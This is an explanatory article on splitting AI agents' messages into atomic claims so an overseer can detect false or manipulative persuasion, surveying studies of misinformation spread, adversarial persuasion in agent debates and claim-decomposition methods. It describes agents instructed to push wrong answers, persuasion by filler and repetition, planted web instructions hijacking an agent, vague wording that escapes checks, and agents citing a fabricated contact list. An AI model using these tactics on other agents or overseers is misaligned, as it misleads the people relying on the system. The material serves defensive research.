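# Splitting AI Agents' Messages into Claims to Detect Manipulative Persuasion

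## What does it mean to check an agent's message claim by claim?

Claim-by-claim checking is a proposed safeguard for AI agents that work together. An overseer splits each message between agents into small statements, checks each one, and records which statements support or undermine others. This is meant to find the part of a message that would lead the receiving agent to a false conclusion, whether the sender is hostile or mistaken.

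### Agents and the messages they send

An agent is a language model that acts on a task over many steps and exchanges messages with other such models. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, such as a web search, a file edit or a payment, observes the result, and repeats. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers delegating tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight.

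Most messages between agents come from delegation. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, gives everyday examples: a planning agent hands work to a coding agent, a customer-service agent asks a payments agent for a refund, and a research agent passes its results to a writing agent. Anthropic's research tool also delegates. According to the company's description, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, one agent plans a search, creates others to search in parallel, and receives a condensed version of what each one found.

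Most such systems use natural language for these messages, as *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes. Earlier software agents used formal languages, which *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) traces to KQML, developed in the early 1990s for exchanging knowledge between programs, and its successor, FIPA ACL. Language models made prose the easy choice, since they already read and write it. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, lists further advantages: people can read the messages, models of different makes can exchange them, and they leave a record for auditing and debugging. The drawbacks are cost and vagueness. A short message may leave out how unsure the sender was or what else it considered.

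There are two alternatives to prose. Agents can pass each other their internal numerical states directly, which can save time and keep more detail, but a person cannot read these messages, and they contain no sentences to check. Designers can also make agents fill in forms, which Reid and colleagues favour. They give the example of an assistant that asks a booking agent for "flights and accommodation" in Sydney. The request is accurate but omits the departure city, so the booking agent assumes the head office and books from the wrong airport. A form with an empty field for the departure airport would have prevented the mistake. Forms work much less well for recommendations than for bookings, because a recommendation has to give reasons, and one agent can persuade another through the reasons it gives.

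An agent that receives a prose message has little besides the text itself to judge it by. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an open standard for communication between agents, lets them cooperate without access to each other's internal state. A digital signature can prove which agent sent a message, but Ghosh points out that the sender is the party in doubt, and a lying agent can sign a false message. Even an agent that wasn't built to lie may send false claims, because an attacker can take over what it writes by planting instructions in a web page it reads. Once a receiver accepts a false claim, every later agent in the chain may reason from it.

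### The overseer

An overseer is the person, model or program that inspects agents' messages and can flag, block or return them. People understand context, but they tire. Reid and colleagues describe reviewers who face so many requests that approval becomes a reflex. A program with fixed rules is fast and doesn't tire. It can test whether an entry is a date or a price lies within a range, but it can't judge whether a reason is good.

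A language model acting as overseer (an LLM judge) can read messages about as fast as agents write them. But the intended receiver is also a language model. If both are built on the same underlying model, they may share blind spots, and a message that persuades one may well persuade the other.

An overseer on the message path holds each message until the check is finished, which delays the work but keeps bad messages from reaching the receiver. An overseer who reads the logs afterwards causes no delay, but can only try to undo what the receiver has already done.

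### Mistakes, persuasion and manipulation

Suppose a coding agent writes to another agent that "the refund tests passed". If the tests failed, the statement is false regardless of the sender's intent. The sender may have made an honest mistake, since language models sometimes report results that never occurred. Such mistakes can spread to other agents. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people during the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a workspace. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, searched for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that came across the file then took it as proof that the list was real. Reid and colleagues report that four agents searched for four days while people kept telling them that there was no list.

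Deception is different in purpose: *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as deliberately causing false beliefs.

Persuasion is broader than either. It means changing what a receiver believes or decides through a message, whether honestly or not. The coding agent persuades honestly if it attaches the test log, explains why the results make a release safe, and leaves the receiver free to find a flaw. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* calls this rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the receiver's scrutiny.

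Manipulation is harder to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. That description fits nagging less well than a misleading chart, since the target of nagging usually knows what is going on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups philosophers' accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and finds counterexamples to all of them. Some philosophers therefore use either-or definitions. A definition of this kind is the most useful for messages between agents: manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading or pressuring the receiver, with or without a false statement. For example, "Every other team has signed off and you are holding up the launch" may be true, but it pressures the receiver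 without addressing whether the software works.

Most philosophical accounts also require that the manipulator intends the effect. An overseer seldom has direct evidence of intention, and how far the word applies to a language model is contested. An overseer can often establish that a message misleads. Determining whether the cause was a mistake or something worse takes other evidence, such as whether the sender's own log already contained the failed test run.

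### The procedure, step by step

Ghosh gives a short example message in which an agent asks a payments agent to refund $120 on order 81. The agent adds that a manager, Alice, approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from the company's server. The records described below are invented.

The overseer first splits the message into atomic claims, which are short statements that each assert one thing and can be checked separately. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which sets out a procedure of this kind, distinguishes claims about the outside world, such as names, figures and citations, from claims about the task, such as its constraints and the decisions so far. Here the message splits into three factual claims and a conclusion, "the payments agent should refund $120 on order 81". The overseer has to replace "this order" with "order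 81" so that the claim makes sense on its own.

The next step is to check each factual claim against evidence, which may support it, contradict it, or do neither. Suppose the approval log contains Alice's approval, the test log shows a failure, and no record of the fetch exists. The evidence then supports the approval claim, contradicts the test claim, and leaves the fetch claim unresolved, which is not the same as false. Ghosh's own protocol uses similar categories (proven, unproven, and failed) and never accepts an agent's report about itself as sufficient proof.

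The overseer then links the claims. One claim supports another if it is a reason for it, and attacks another if it is a reason against it. Alice's approval, for example, supports the refund. The result is an argument graph, with claims as points and these relations as arrows. The overseer can also add claims that the sender left out. If the payment records show a refund on order 81 yesterday, the overseer can add "the customer already has the money," which attacks the conclusion.

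A graph of this kind can persist across messages. In *From Spark to Fire*, each point in the graph has a source and time, and the system compares every new claim with those it has already confirmed to see whether the new one repeats, conflicts with or adds to them. The system keeps unverified claims in the graph but leaves them out of the context that agents may rely on.

Once the claims are linked, the overseer computes which conclusions to accept. One simple rule is to accept a claim if every claim that attacks it has been rejected. In the refund example, "the customer already has the money" attacks today's request, and nothing attacks that claim, so the overseer rejects the request. If the bank had returned yesterday's payment, that fact would attack "the customer already has the money", and the overseer would reject that claim and accept the request. The overseer also needs a rule for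 claims that support other claims. The failed tests remove one reason for the refund, and the system's designer has to decide whether Alice's approval is enough without it.

Finally, the overseer acts on the result. It can pass the message on unchanged, pass it on with the claim about the tests flagged, block it, or return it to the sender with a request to rerun the tests.

### What the extra work is for

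Checking each claim separately can show which part of a message is wrong. If a claim about a test run is contradicted, for example, someone can rerun the tests. Giving the whole message one verdict would be much simpler, but if that verdict is only "suspicious", the sender doesn't know what to fix and the receiver doesn't know what to disregard.

The intermediate results also give an auditor a record to review later. Reid and colleagues observe that in a chain of agents, the information about what happened is scattered across many contexts, and no single log holds all of it. A list of claims, each with the evidence the overseer had at the time, lets the auditor see where the error entered and whether the overseer could have caught it.

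The remaining hope is that tone will have less influence on an overseer that is itself a language model. Urgency, flattery and an air of expertise come from a message's wording, and much of that wording disappears when the overseer reduces the message to bare claims.

However, each step can go wrong, and the errors add up. If splitting, checking and linking were each right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 73% of the time.

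A message may also give the procedure very little to catch hold of. Take this one, also invented, from a company's purchasing agent to the agent that places its orders:

> Supplier B delivered late. We lost two customers. Supplier A quotes 4% less per unit. We should switch to A today.

The message is a half-truth because every factual sentence in it is true, but together they lead the receiver to a false conclusion. The two customers left before the late delivery, and A's quote leaves out shipping. With shipping included, A costs more than B.

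### Two accuracy scores

Researchers who measure how well software performs these steps mostly report one of two numbers, F1 or AUC.

F1 suits tasks in which the software has to pick items out. Suppose a batch of messages contains 10 false claims. A checker flags 8 claims, and 6 of those are in fact false. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 6/8 or 0.75. Its recall, the share of the false claims that it found, is 6/10 or 0.60. F1 combines the two:

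$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a checker cannot score well by flagging every claim (perfect recall but very low precision) or by flagging only the claim it is most confident about. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

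AUC suits detectors that score each item without setting a cutoff. It is the chance that the detector scores a random good item above a random bad one. Suppose a detector gives three honest messages trustworthiness scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two manipulative ones 0.5 and 0.2. The honest message scores higher in five of the six possible honest-manipulative pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83%. A detector that guesses gets 50%.

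A high AUC does not guarantee a usable alarm. AUC measures only how well a detector ranks messages, and when manipulative messages are rare, even a detector that ranks well can raise more false alarms than true ones, whatever threshold the overseer chooses. F1 accounts for false alarms, but only at one threshold and for one mix of good and bad items, and it can change a great deal with a different mix.

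## Are agents swayed by false content or by persuasive style?

Checking a message claim by claim makes sense if false claims mislead agents. But an overseer could check every claim and still miss what misled an agent if it was swayed by the message's length, confidence or insistence.

Researchers have tested this with two kinds of experiment, which give quite different impressions of how much persuasion matters. In one, an agent has picked up bad information by mistake. In the other, the researchers instruct an agent to persuade the others of a wrong answer.

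### What a misleading passage does to one agent

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied honest mistakes. They built a dataset, MINT, from 1,142 questions of three kinds: factual questions that take several steps to answer, fill-in-the-blank sentences that require common sense (from the WinoGrande test), and questions about whether most people would find an action ethical. For each question, a language model wrote one plainly worded false statement that pointed towards a wrong answer. It then rewrote the statement in eight styles: clickbait, hoax, rumour, satire, propaganda, framing, conspiracy theory and an unconstrained rewrite. This produced nine passages per question, or 10,278 in all.

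The researchers gave these passages as "extra information" to Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, three open-weight models that anyone can download and run. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy (the share of questions it answered correctly) by 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model and the task. Extra text alone did not explain the loss, because meaningless filler, Wikipedia text on another topic and false passages written for other questions changed accuracy by at most 0.06, with one exception of 0.19. Relevant true passages generally raised accuracy.

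Style mattered much less, though its effects weren't negligible. Compared with stating the false fact plainly, presenting it in a hoax style multiplied the odds of an error (the chance of a wrong answer divided by the chance of a right one) by 1.28, the largest increase. Clickbait multiplied the odds by 0.67, the largest decrease. If the plain fact misled an agent 40% of the time, these ratios would give about 46% for hoaxes and 31% for clickbait.

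Part of that gap may be due to a difference in content. One MINT question is which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855. The clickbait version promises a shocking answer but never names a country, so it gives the reader little to believe. Human annotators checked 385 of the texts and found about 76% faithful to the original false fact.

A further experiment separates wording from content more cleanly. GPT-OSS paraphrased Llama-3.3's passages, with instructions to preserve every claim, and Llama-3.3 then read the paraphrases. In another condition, GPT-OSS invented its own false facts.

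| Loss of accuracy for Llama-3.3 | Factual questions | Ethical questions | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Same claims, new wording | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| New false facts | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

On WinoGrande, rewording made almost no difference, while new content doubled the loss. The results on the factual questions are less clear, because the increase there was small and rewording accounts for much of it.

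"False content" is a slightly misleading name for the harmful content. Two of the models also judged the passages. They called only 12% and 31% of the plain false facts on WinoGrande false, but judged that 68% and 58% supported the wrong answer. WinoGrande sentences describe invented scenes, so a statement has little to contradict. An overseer that checked only whether each claim was false would have let most of these through, so it would also need to check which conclusion the claim supports.

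### How the mistake reaches other agents

Both judges confirmed 27% to 48% of the passages as misleading, depending on the task, and Becker and colleagues used only these in the debates. On the two-option tasks, the confirmed passages harmed a single agent three to seven times as much as the unconfirmed ones. The debate results therefore come from unusually effective misinformation.

Three copies of one model discussed each question for up to five turns, always speaking in the same order. Anywhere from zero to three of them had read the misleading passage. The group's answer was either the result of an anonymous vote or the last speaker's answer, which the researchers call consensus. For comparison, they gave the passage to the same number of copies in a group of three that answered independently, and took the majority answer. Both groups had the same number of misinformed members, so any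 difference between their answers should come from the discussion.

The accuracy of GPT-OSS on 114 ethical questions shows the pattern:

| Misinformed members | Independent majority | Debate, then vote | Debate, last speaker decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

When one of the three agents was misinformed, the independent majority did almost as well as before, because the other two outvoted it. In a debate, the misinformed agent could talk to the other two before the group decided. Across all models and tasks, debate with one misinformed agent was never significantly better than the independent majority. On the ethical questions, it was worse for every model, by 0.07 to 0.12 under voting.

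Once most members had read the passage, discussion usually helped, by as much as 0.24 under voting and 0.29 under consensus. Llama-3.3 on WinoGrande was an exception. Three misinformed agents still scored 0.16 to 0.45 lower after debating than a single agent that had never seen the passage. A debate also used roughly ten times as much text as the independent answers. *The Cost Of Consensus* (2026) had teams of ten identical agents debate hard questions for three rounds, and likewise found that agents did better when each corrected its own work alone.

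Becker and colleagues explain the spread by how often listeners disagreed with the misinformed agent. When GPT-OSS debated the ethical questions and the misinformed agent started with the wrong answer, listeners disagreed with it in 76% of cases. By the next turn, 20% of those who disagreed had switched to its answer, or about 15 per 100 listeners. Listeners disagreed with an uninformed agent only 7% of the time, and about half of those switched, or 3 to 4 per 100. The misinformed agent persuaded a smaller share of the listeners who disagreed with it, but about ten times as many disagreed.

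This doesn't prove that its arguments were weak, because an uninformed agent that disagrees with its peers usually has the right answer, which is easier to defend. Truth had some advantage in these discussions. On WinoGrande, one correctly informed agent produced 48% to 81% of the improvement that three such agents did, while one misinformed agent produced only 25% to 28% of the corresponding loss.

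Speaking order also mattered. Listeners who disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first. Some of this gap may arise because agents counted as disagreeing with the first speaker have already heard and rejected its case, while those counted as disagreeing with the last speaker have not yet heard it. Under consensus, the last speaker has a more direct advantage because its answer becomes the group's.

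### A warning that helped and a verifier that came too late

The simpler of two remedies Becker and colleagues tried was a sentence in every agent's instructions warning that any extra information might be unreliable and telling the agents to check it against the task and their own knowledge. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 0.18 under voting and 0.28 under consensus. When only one agent was misinformed, the warning helped under voting only where the other two weren't already determining the outcome, and it raised accuracy there by 0.06 to 0.10.

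A warning like this could also make agents distrust accurate information. Under voting, the researchers found no significant loss when the passage was true or when there was no passage. Under consensus, however, GLM-4.7's score on WinoGrande fell by 0.07 even when there was no passage.

The other remedy looks much more like claim checking. Just before the final vote, a verifier read the discussion, listed every factual claim that the task did not support, and marked each one as plausible or doubtful. The agents saw this list when they gave their final answers and voted. The list changed between 2% and 25% of final answers, but it never raised accuracy by more than chance could explain. On the ethical questions, it lowered accuracy by 0.07 for Llama-3.3 and 0.08 for GLM-4.7.

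The researchers attribute the result to the list arriving after the agents had already stated their solutions, and conclude that a remedy has to enter the discussion itself. That is plausible, but they did not test it by running the verifier earlier. The verifier was also handicapped by having no outside evidence, only its own knowledge, and by having to list any claim that went beyond the question. On a common-sense task, correct arguments contain such claims too, and a list that casts doubt on both sides gives an agent little reason to change its mind in the right direction. The result counts against checking late and without evidence, but it does not show what a check with evidence could do before the message arrives.

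### Agents instructed to persuade

Work on deliberate persuasion between agents goes back at least to *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, and one had instructions to defend a wrong answer throughout. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. With GPT-3.5, majority-vote accuracy fell by 0.20 to 0.30 between the first round and the last, while agreement with the adversary rose by 0.28 to 0.40. With three small open models, accuracy fell by 0.09 to 0.25.

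The accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the test, changed only slightly, by between −0.06 and +0.09, and its agreement with the adversary fell on all four sets of questions. When the researchers strengthened the adversary's arguments on the questions about misconceptions, the attack became modestly more effective in most cases. Adding agents or rounds gave little protection.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report in *When collaboration fails* that one adversarial agent making coherent, confident and misleading arguments lowered a group's accuracy by 10% to 40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents, adding rounds or giving simple instructions to be careful did not reliably prevent this.

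Both studies show that an adversary can sway a group, but they don't isolate which part of its message is persuasive. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by changing the message while keeping its wrong conclusion. Seven models tried to persuade one another on almost 10,000 multiple-choice questions, and the study counted only questions that the receiver had first answered correctly. Some were reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. When such a model sent its thinking along with its argument, the share of receivers that switched to the wrong answer rose by 21 percentage points on average.

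For one pair of small models, they then replaced the thinking with other text:

| What accompanied the argument | Receivers who switched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 66% |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 62% |
| Random text of the same length | 62% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 71% |
| Another model's thinking on the same question | 32% |

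Filler persuaded agents nearly as well as an argument did, and repetition worked better. A claim check would find nothing false in filler. Content still had some influence. Messages sent with another model's thinking, which could conflict with the argument, were less persuasive than messages sent with no thinking.

These figures come from a narrow test. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the receiver could reply with only a single letter. The correct answer was always option A and the wrong one option D. Swapping these positions changed the rates but not the pattern across models.

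Receivers were harder to persuade when they could think first. Turning on a model's thinking mode cut the share that gave in by 3 percentage points on average, and by 10 points when the persuader also sent its own thinking. Zhao and colleagues also told receivers to identify misleading or irrelevant statements in the message before answering, which lowered persuasion for several models. This instruction also let receivers reason instead of replying with one letter, which may explain some of the benefit. The researchers add that the instruction can make agents reject useful corrections.

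The models were easier to persuade on matters of opinion than on questions with a correct answer. In one test, the researchers passed an argument along a chain of agents, each restating it for the next. On opinion questions, the final agent changed its answer in 11% of cases when the first agent addressed it directly, and in 32% after three steps. On factual questions, the rate stayed at about 8%. Restating an argument can evidently make it more persuasive, at least when the question has no correct answer.

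### Do the findings conflict?

Becker and colleagues conclude that a misinformed agent is no more persuasive than its peers, whereas Kraidia and colleagues treat persuasion as the source of the danger. Much of the difference comes from what the agents were doing. The misinformed agents were honest and could change their minds. On the ethical questions, 53% to 64% of them held the wrong answer in the first turn, but only 31% to 47% still held it in the third. An adversary instructed to defend its answer keeps disagreeing.

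If the spread of a wrong answer depends on how often an agent disagrees and how often its listeners then give way, an adversary can do more damage just by never conceding, even if it argues no better than an honest agent. To find out whether its arguments add to the damage, an experiment would have to compare it with an agent that repeats the same wrong answer just as persistently but gives no reasons.

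The warnings also influenced different agents in the two settings. In an honest group, a misinformed agent that reads "this may be unreliable" can drop the passage, and the benefit was largest when every agent had read such a passage. An adversary already knows which answer it has to defend, so only its listeners can use a warning. The poor results for simple instructions against adversaries are therefore compatible with the good results for honest groups.

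The disagreement about style is more real, although the two main studies varied different things. Becker and colleagues varied the style of a passage that a single agent read. Their main debates all used the plain false fact, and the agents wrote their own messages about it. Their finding that style hardly matters therefore comes from an agent reading a document, which may differ from being addressed by another agent. Zhao and colleagues varied the length and repetition of the message itself, not its genre. The results on length conflict, since longer misleading passages in MINT led to slightly fewer errors, while longer filler persuaded more receivers.

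Models from different companies may also influence each other unequally, which groups of identical copies can't show. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* had three different models honestly debate what was wrong with a plant. When changing its verdict, Qwen-VL cited GPT-4.1's reasoning 882 times, while GPT-4.1 cited Qwen-VL's 145 times. Grok-4.20 was among the less accurate models, but it also often swayed Qwen-VL and revised its own verdict in just 1.3% of cases. The citation counts are raw, so they reflect both how persuasive a model was and how often the others disagreed with it.

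This evidence makes a fairly strong case for inspecting claims. Misleading content did large and consistent harm across three models and three tasks, while the best evidence that empty wording sways agents comes from one weak receiver that had to answer immediately. Wording can still matter in other ways. In an experiment on checking messages claim by claim, false claims phrased to fit an agent's role spread far more than plainly stated ones.

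Splitting a message into claims should also weaken the tricks that worked on the weak receiver, since filler contains no claims and a repeated conclusion counts once. But if the overseer forwards the original message with a flag attached, the receiver still reads all the filler and repetition. Stubbornness and speaking order are harder to deal with because neither is visible in a single message. An overseer that keeps a record across messages could notice when an agent brings back a rejected claim, and the system's designer can control who speaks last.

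## How is a message split into claims, and what is lost in the splitting?

An overseer that works claim by claim checks only the list of claims that a splitter made from the message, not the message itself. If the splitter drops a "probably" or skips a sentence, the later steps may have no way to detect the omission. Researchers call this step decomposition and developed it mainly to check long chatbot answers against sources such as Wikipedia, so most of the measurements below come from those answers, not from messages between agents.

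### The steps

A language model usually splits a message into claims by following written instructions. The purchasing agent's message is again an example: "Supplier B delivered late. We lost two customers. Supplier A quotes 4% less per unit. We should switch to A today."

The splitter first selects the sentences that make checkable claims. The first three sentences qualify. The last is a recommendation, which a fact-checking program would normally discard, but an overseer has to keep it because it is the conclusion that the other claims support.

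Next, the splitter rewrites each claim so that it keeps its meaning when read alone, a step called decontextualisation. "We" becomes the company's name, "today" becomes a date, and "4% less" becomes "4% less than Supplier B". The splitter then divides any sentence that still asserts several things, and discards duplicates. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) finds duplicates by turning each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and drops a claim if its similarity to another is at least 0.92 out of 1. Some methods split first and restore the context afterwards.

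FActScore (Min et al., 2023) made this approach popular. According to *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024), a language model breaks a text into atomic facts, a second model checks each fact against a trusted source, and the score is the percentage of facts that the source supports. A text with 30 supported facts out of 40 scores 75%. The score doesn't measure how the facts fit together, so true facts in a misleading order can still score well, as a later section shows.

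FActScore splits text very finely and has no separate step for restoring context. Its output can include "He was a director" with no indication of who "he" is. It can also include trivial claims, such as that a certain date is a date.

### What makes a split good

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, judge a split by three qualities. Entailment requires that if the text is true, every claim taken from it is true. Coverage requires that the claims include everything checkable in the text and leave out the rest. The third quality is decontextualisation.

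They deliberately leave out atomicity, the requirement that each claim assert only one thing, because there is no natural point at which to stop splitting. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim about each state's plastic bag ban, but it also contains the claims "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, does reward fine splitting, as long as the claims don't repeat each other. Besides completeness and correctness, which correspond roughly to coverage and entailment, Huang measures variety. A model groups claims that overlap in meaning, and the score is

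$$-\sum_C P(C)\log P(C)$$

where $P(C)$ is the share of the claims in group $C$. Four unrelated claims score 1.39 with natural logarithms. If three of the four are paraphrases, the score falls to 0.56, and a text left unsplit scores zero.

These scores come from a model that Huang trained on splits of 180 Wikipedia summaries. It was correct on 99% of its own test cases, but only 72% of those in MultiNLI, a general entailment test on which existing models got 81% to 94%. It may therefore be unreliable on splits that differ from its training data.

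### Claimify and its test for missing context

Metropolitansky and Larson also built a splitter, Claimify. It first selects the checkable sentences and removes any uncheckable parts. It then looks for ambiguity. For example, "They will update the policy next year" is ambiguous if the context doesn't make clear who "they" are or which policy is meant. If readers would probably not agree on one interpretation, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Otherwise it rewrites the sentence and splits it into claims, putting inferred context in brackets so readers can see what came from outside the sentence.

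Discarding ambiguous sentences makes sense when the aim is to avoid misquoting a chatbot. But if an overseer discarded them, a hostile agent could avoid scrutiny by writing vaguely. Asking the sender to clarify them would be safer.

The researchers compared Claimify with three other splitters, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. VeriScore extracts only checkable claims. SAFE splits text as FActScore does, then restores context to the claims. DnD, from Wanner and colleagues, splits and restores context in one step.

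| | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details kept out | Claims that pass the context test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

Claimify has the best balance, but it missed about one checkable detail in eight. Nearly all of VeriScore's claims followed from the text, yet it missed 44% of the checkable details, so entailment alone is not enough. GPT-4o did both the splitting and the grading. The researchers agreed with its grading on 75 of 80 entailment judgements and 97% of the coverage labels they reviewed.

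The context test in the last column is the most original part of the work. People often disagree about whether a claim has enough context, so Metropolitansky and Larson test whether adding the missing context would change the fact-checking verdict. Suppose a text reports that John Smith supported government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles, and the splitter produces "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might find that he opposes regulating AI and call the claim false, although the original sentence is true.

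To detect such cases, a language model writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible. The test then searches for evidence on each version separately and checks each against its own results. If the two verdicts differ, the missing context mattered and the claim fails. The claim also fails if both versions are supported but the evidence for the original doesn't support the longer version. For example, a search on "Miller has been described as an architect" might find a man who designs buildings, when the text meant the architect of an immigration policy.

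With Google as the search engine, the verdict changed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims, and another 7.9% received the right verdict but possibly for the wrong reason. The four splitters differ by less than three percentage points on this test, so better instructions have solved only a small part of the problem.

Passing the test doesn't mean the verdict was correct, since both versions can fail in the same way. The test is also easier to pass with public facts than it would be with agents' messages. Only one court halted the 2000 Florida recount, so a search engine can find which one "the court" refers to, whereas "the order" in a company's log could be any of thousands.

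### The supplier message, split coarsely and finely

A coarse split of the purchasing agent's message might contain two claims:

- Supplier B delivered late, and the company lost two customers.
- Supplier A quotes 4% less per unit than Supplier B, so the company should switch to A today.

A fine split might contain nine:

- Supplier B made a delivery.
- The delivery was late.
- The company lost customers.
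- The number of customers lost was two.
- Supplier A gave a quote.
- The quote is a price per unit.
- The quote is 4% below Supplier B's price.
- The company should switch to Supplier A.
- The switch should happen today.

The coarse version keeps the sender's reasoning visible because it presents the quote as a reason to switch and mentions the late delivery with the lost customers. But if the company lost only one customer, the checker would have to reject the whole first claim, including the true part about the delivery. The fine version would show exactly which detail was wrong, but it also requires checking whether Supplier A gave a quote at all, and it omits which delivery was late. For this message, one claim per sentence is probably best.

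The receiver is likely to infer, wrongly, that the company lost two customers because of the late delivery, but neither version contains that claim. A splitter that outputs only what the message entails can't add it. Decontextualisation can't restore the missing shipping cost either. When the overseer adds implied or omitted claims, it should mark them as its own so that nobody attributes them to the sender.

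### Training a splitter

How finely to split a message depends partly on the model that checks the claims. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that some checkers did not perform best on claims as small as FActScore's. Its method, DyDecomp, trains a small program to decide when to split further, using the checker's confidence as the reward. An ordinary language model with fixed instructions still does the splitting.

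Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained the splitter itself. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 13,700 sentences that a model fifty times larger had split. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the smaller model for correct formatting, for splits that led the checker to the right verdict, and for claims that met a list of quality criteria.

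The researchers tested the trained splitter on six sets of chatbot text, measuring F1 averaged over supported and unsupported texts. It scored 71.8 with about 8 claims per text, while splitting with FActScore's instructions scored 65.5 with about 23. Before training, the small model scored 69.2 with the researchers' own instructions, and the large model scored 71.1. Training therefore mostly saves money by letting a small model do what a much larger one could already do.

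DyDecomp scored 65.9 with fewer than two claims per text, though with a different checker. It identified only 8% of unsupported long chatbot answers, compared with 50% for the trained splitter. An answer with one false detail among many true ones looks mostly right unless someone separates out that detail. An overseer looking for one misleading claim in a long message would face the same problem.

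A splitter trained with only the checker's success as its reward made fewer, larger claims, and its score on an unfamiliar set of questions fell from 68.6 to 64.9. Huang also trains small splitters with rewards, using the three *DecMetrics* scores. This avoids tying the splitters to one checker but makes them depend on the scoring model.

### Hedges, conditions, sources and connectives

Small words often determine what a sentence commits its author to. Suppose the purchasing agent had written a more careful message, and a careless splitter had processed it:

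| In the message | After the split |
|---|---|
| B will probably deliver late again. | B will deliver late again. |
| If the quote holds, A is cheaper. | A is cheaper. |
| The auditor says B is short of cash. | B is short of cash. |
| A is cheaper; therefore we should switch. | A is cheaper. We should switch. |

Dropping "probably", "if the quote holds" or "the auditor says" makes the claim stronger than the message. The overseer may then blame the sender for a false statement it never made, or pass on a guess as a fact. An entailment check should catch these errors, because the message could be true while the new claim is false. It can't catch the loss of "therefore", because both remaining claims follow from the message. The inference from one claim to the other is lost, and that may be where the reasoning fails.

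Standard quality measures can miss this. Tran and colleagues discuss the sentence "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline". Splitting it into a claim about the database and a claim about the website gets perfect scores for atomicity and for preserving names and numbers. They point out that the website claim no longer includes the time. It also no longer includes the cause, and neither measure detects that loss. Their repair program splits claims at adverbial clauses, which include "because" clauses. "If the quote holds" is also an adverbial clause, so the program could turn that condition into an assertion that the quote holds.

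A claim can also lose its source when a program restores context. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) adds information from the surrounding text to make a sentence clear, but deliberately leaves out attribution to keep the sentence close to its original form. If one sentence names the auditor and the next reports what the auditor found, the second could end up without a source.

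Lost hedges can lead agents to make mistakes, as a test of memory software showed. Products such as mem0 and LangMem turn conversations into short standalone facts, much as a splitter does. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave both products four conversations that mentioned early on that a user called Alice was an administrator. She later lost that status, but the conversations didn't include the change. Both products stored her promotion as a flat statement, with no sign that it might be out of date. Although nobody had attacked the system, an agent relying on that statement wrongly granted 69% to 75% of her access requests.

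Kwon also varied the wording. When the memory contained a plain assertion that Alice was an administrator, all five models tested wrongly granted access in 81% of cases. When the assertion was hedged with "probably", the two Claude models never did, and the other three did in 24% to 40% of cases. "Reportedly" helped much less, and most models treated it like a plain assertion. These results come from a few constructed scenarios, and the exact rates depend on the mix of requests, but "probably" clearly affected the receiving models' decisions. A splitter that removes such a hedge can therefore do harm even when nobody is lying.

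Two remedies keep more of this information. Magomere and colleagues' splitter lists relations such as cause, time, attribution and negation before it splits, so it can preserve them. The researchers did not measure how much this step helps by itself.

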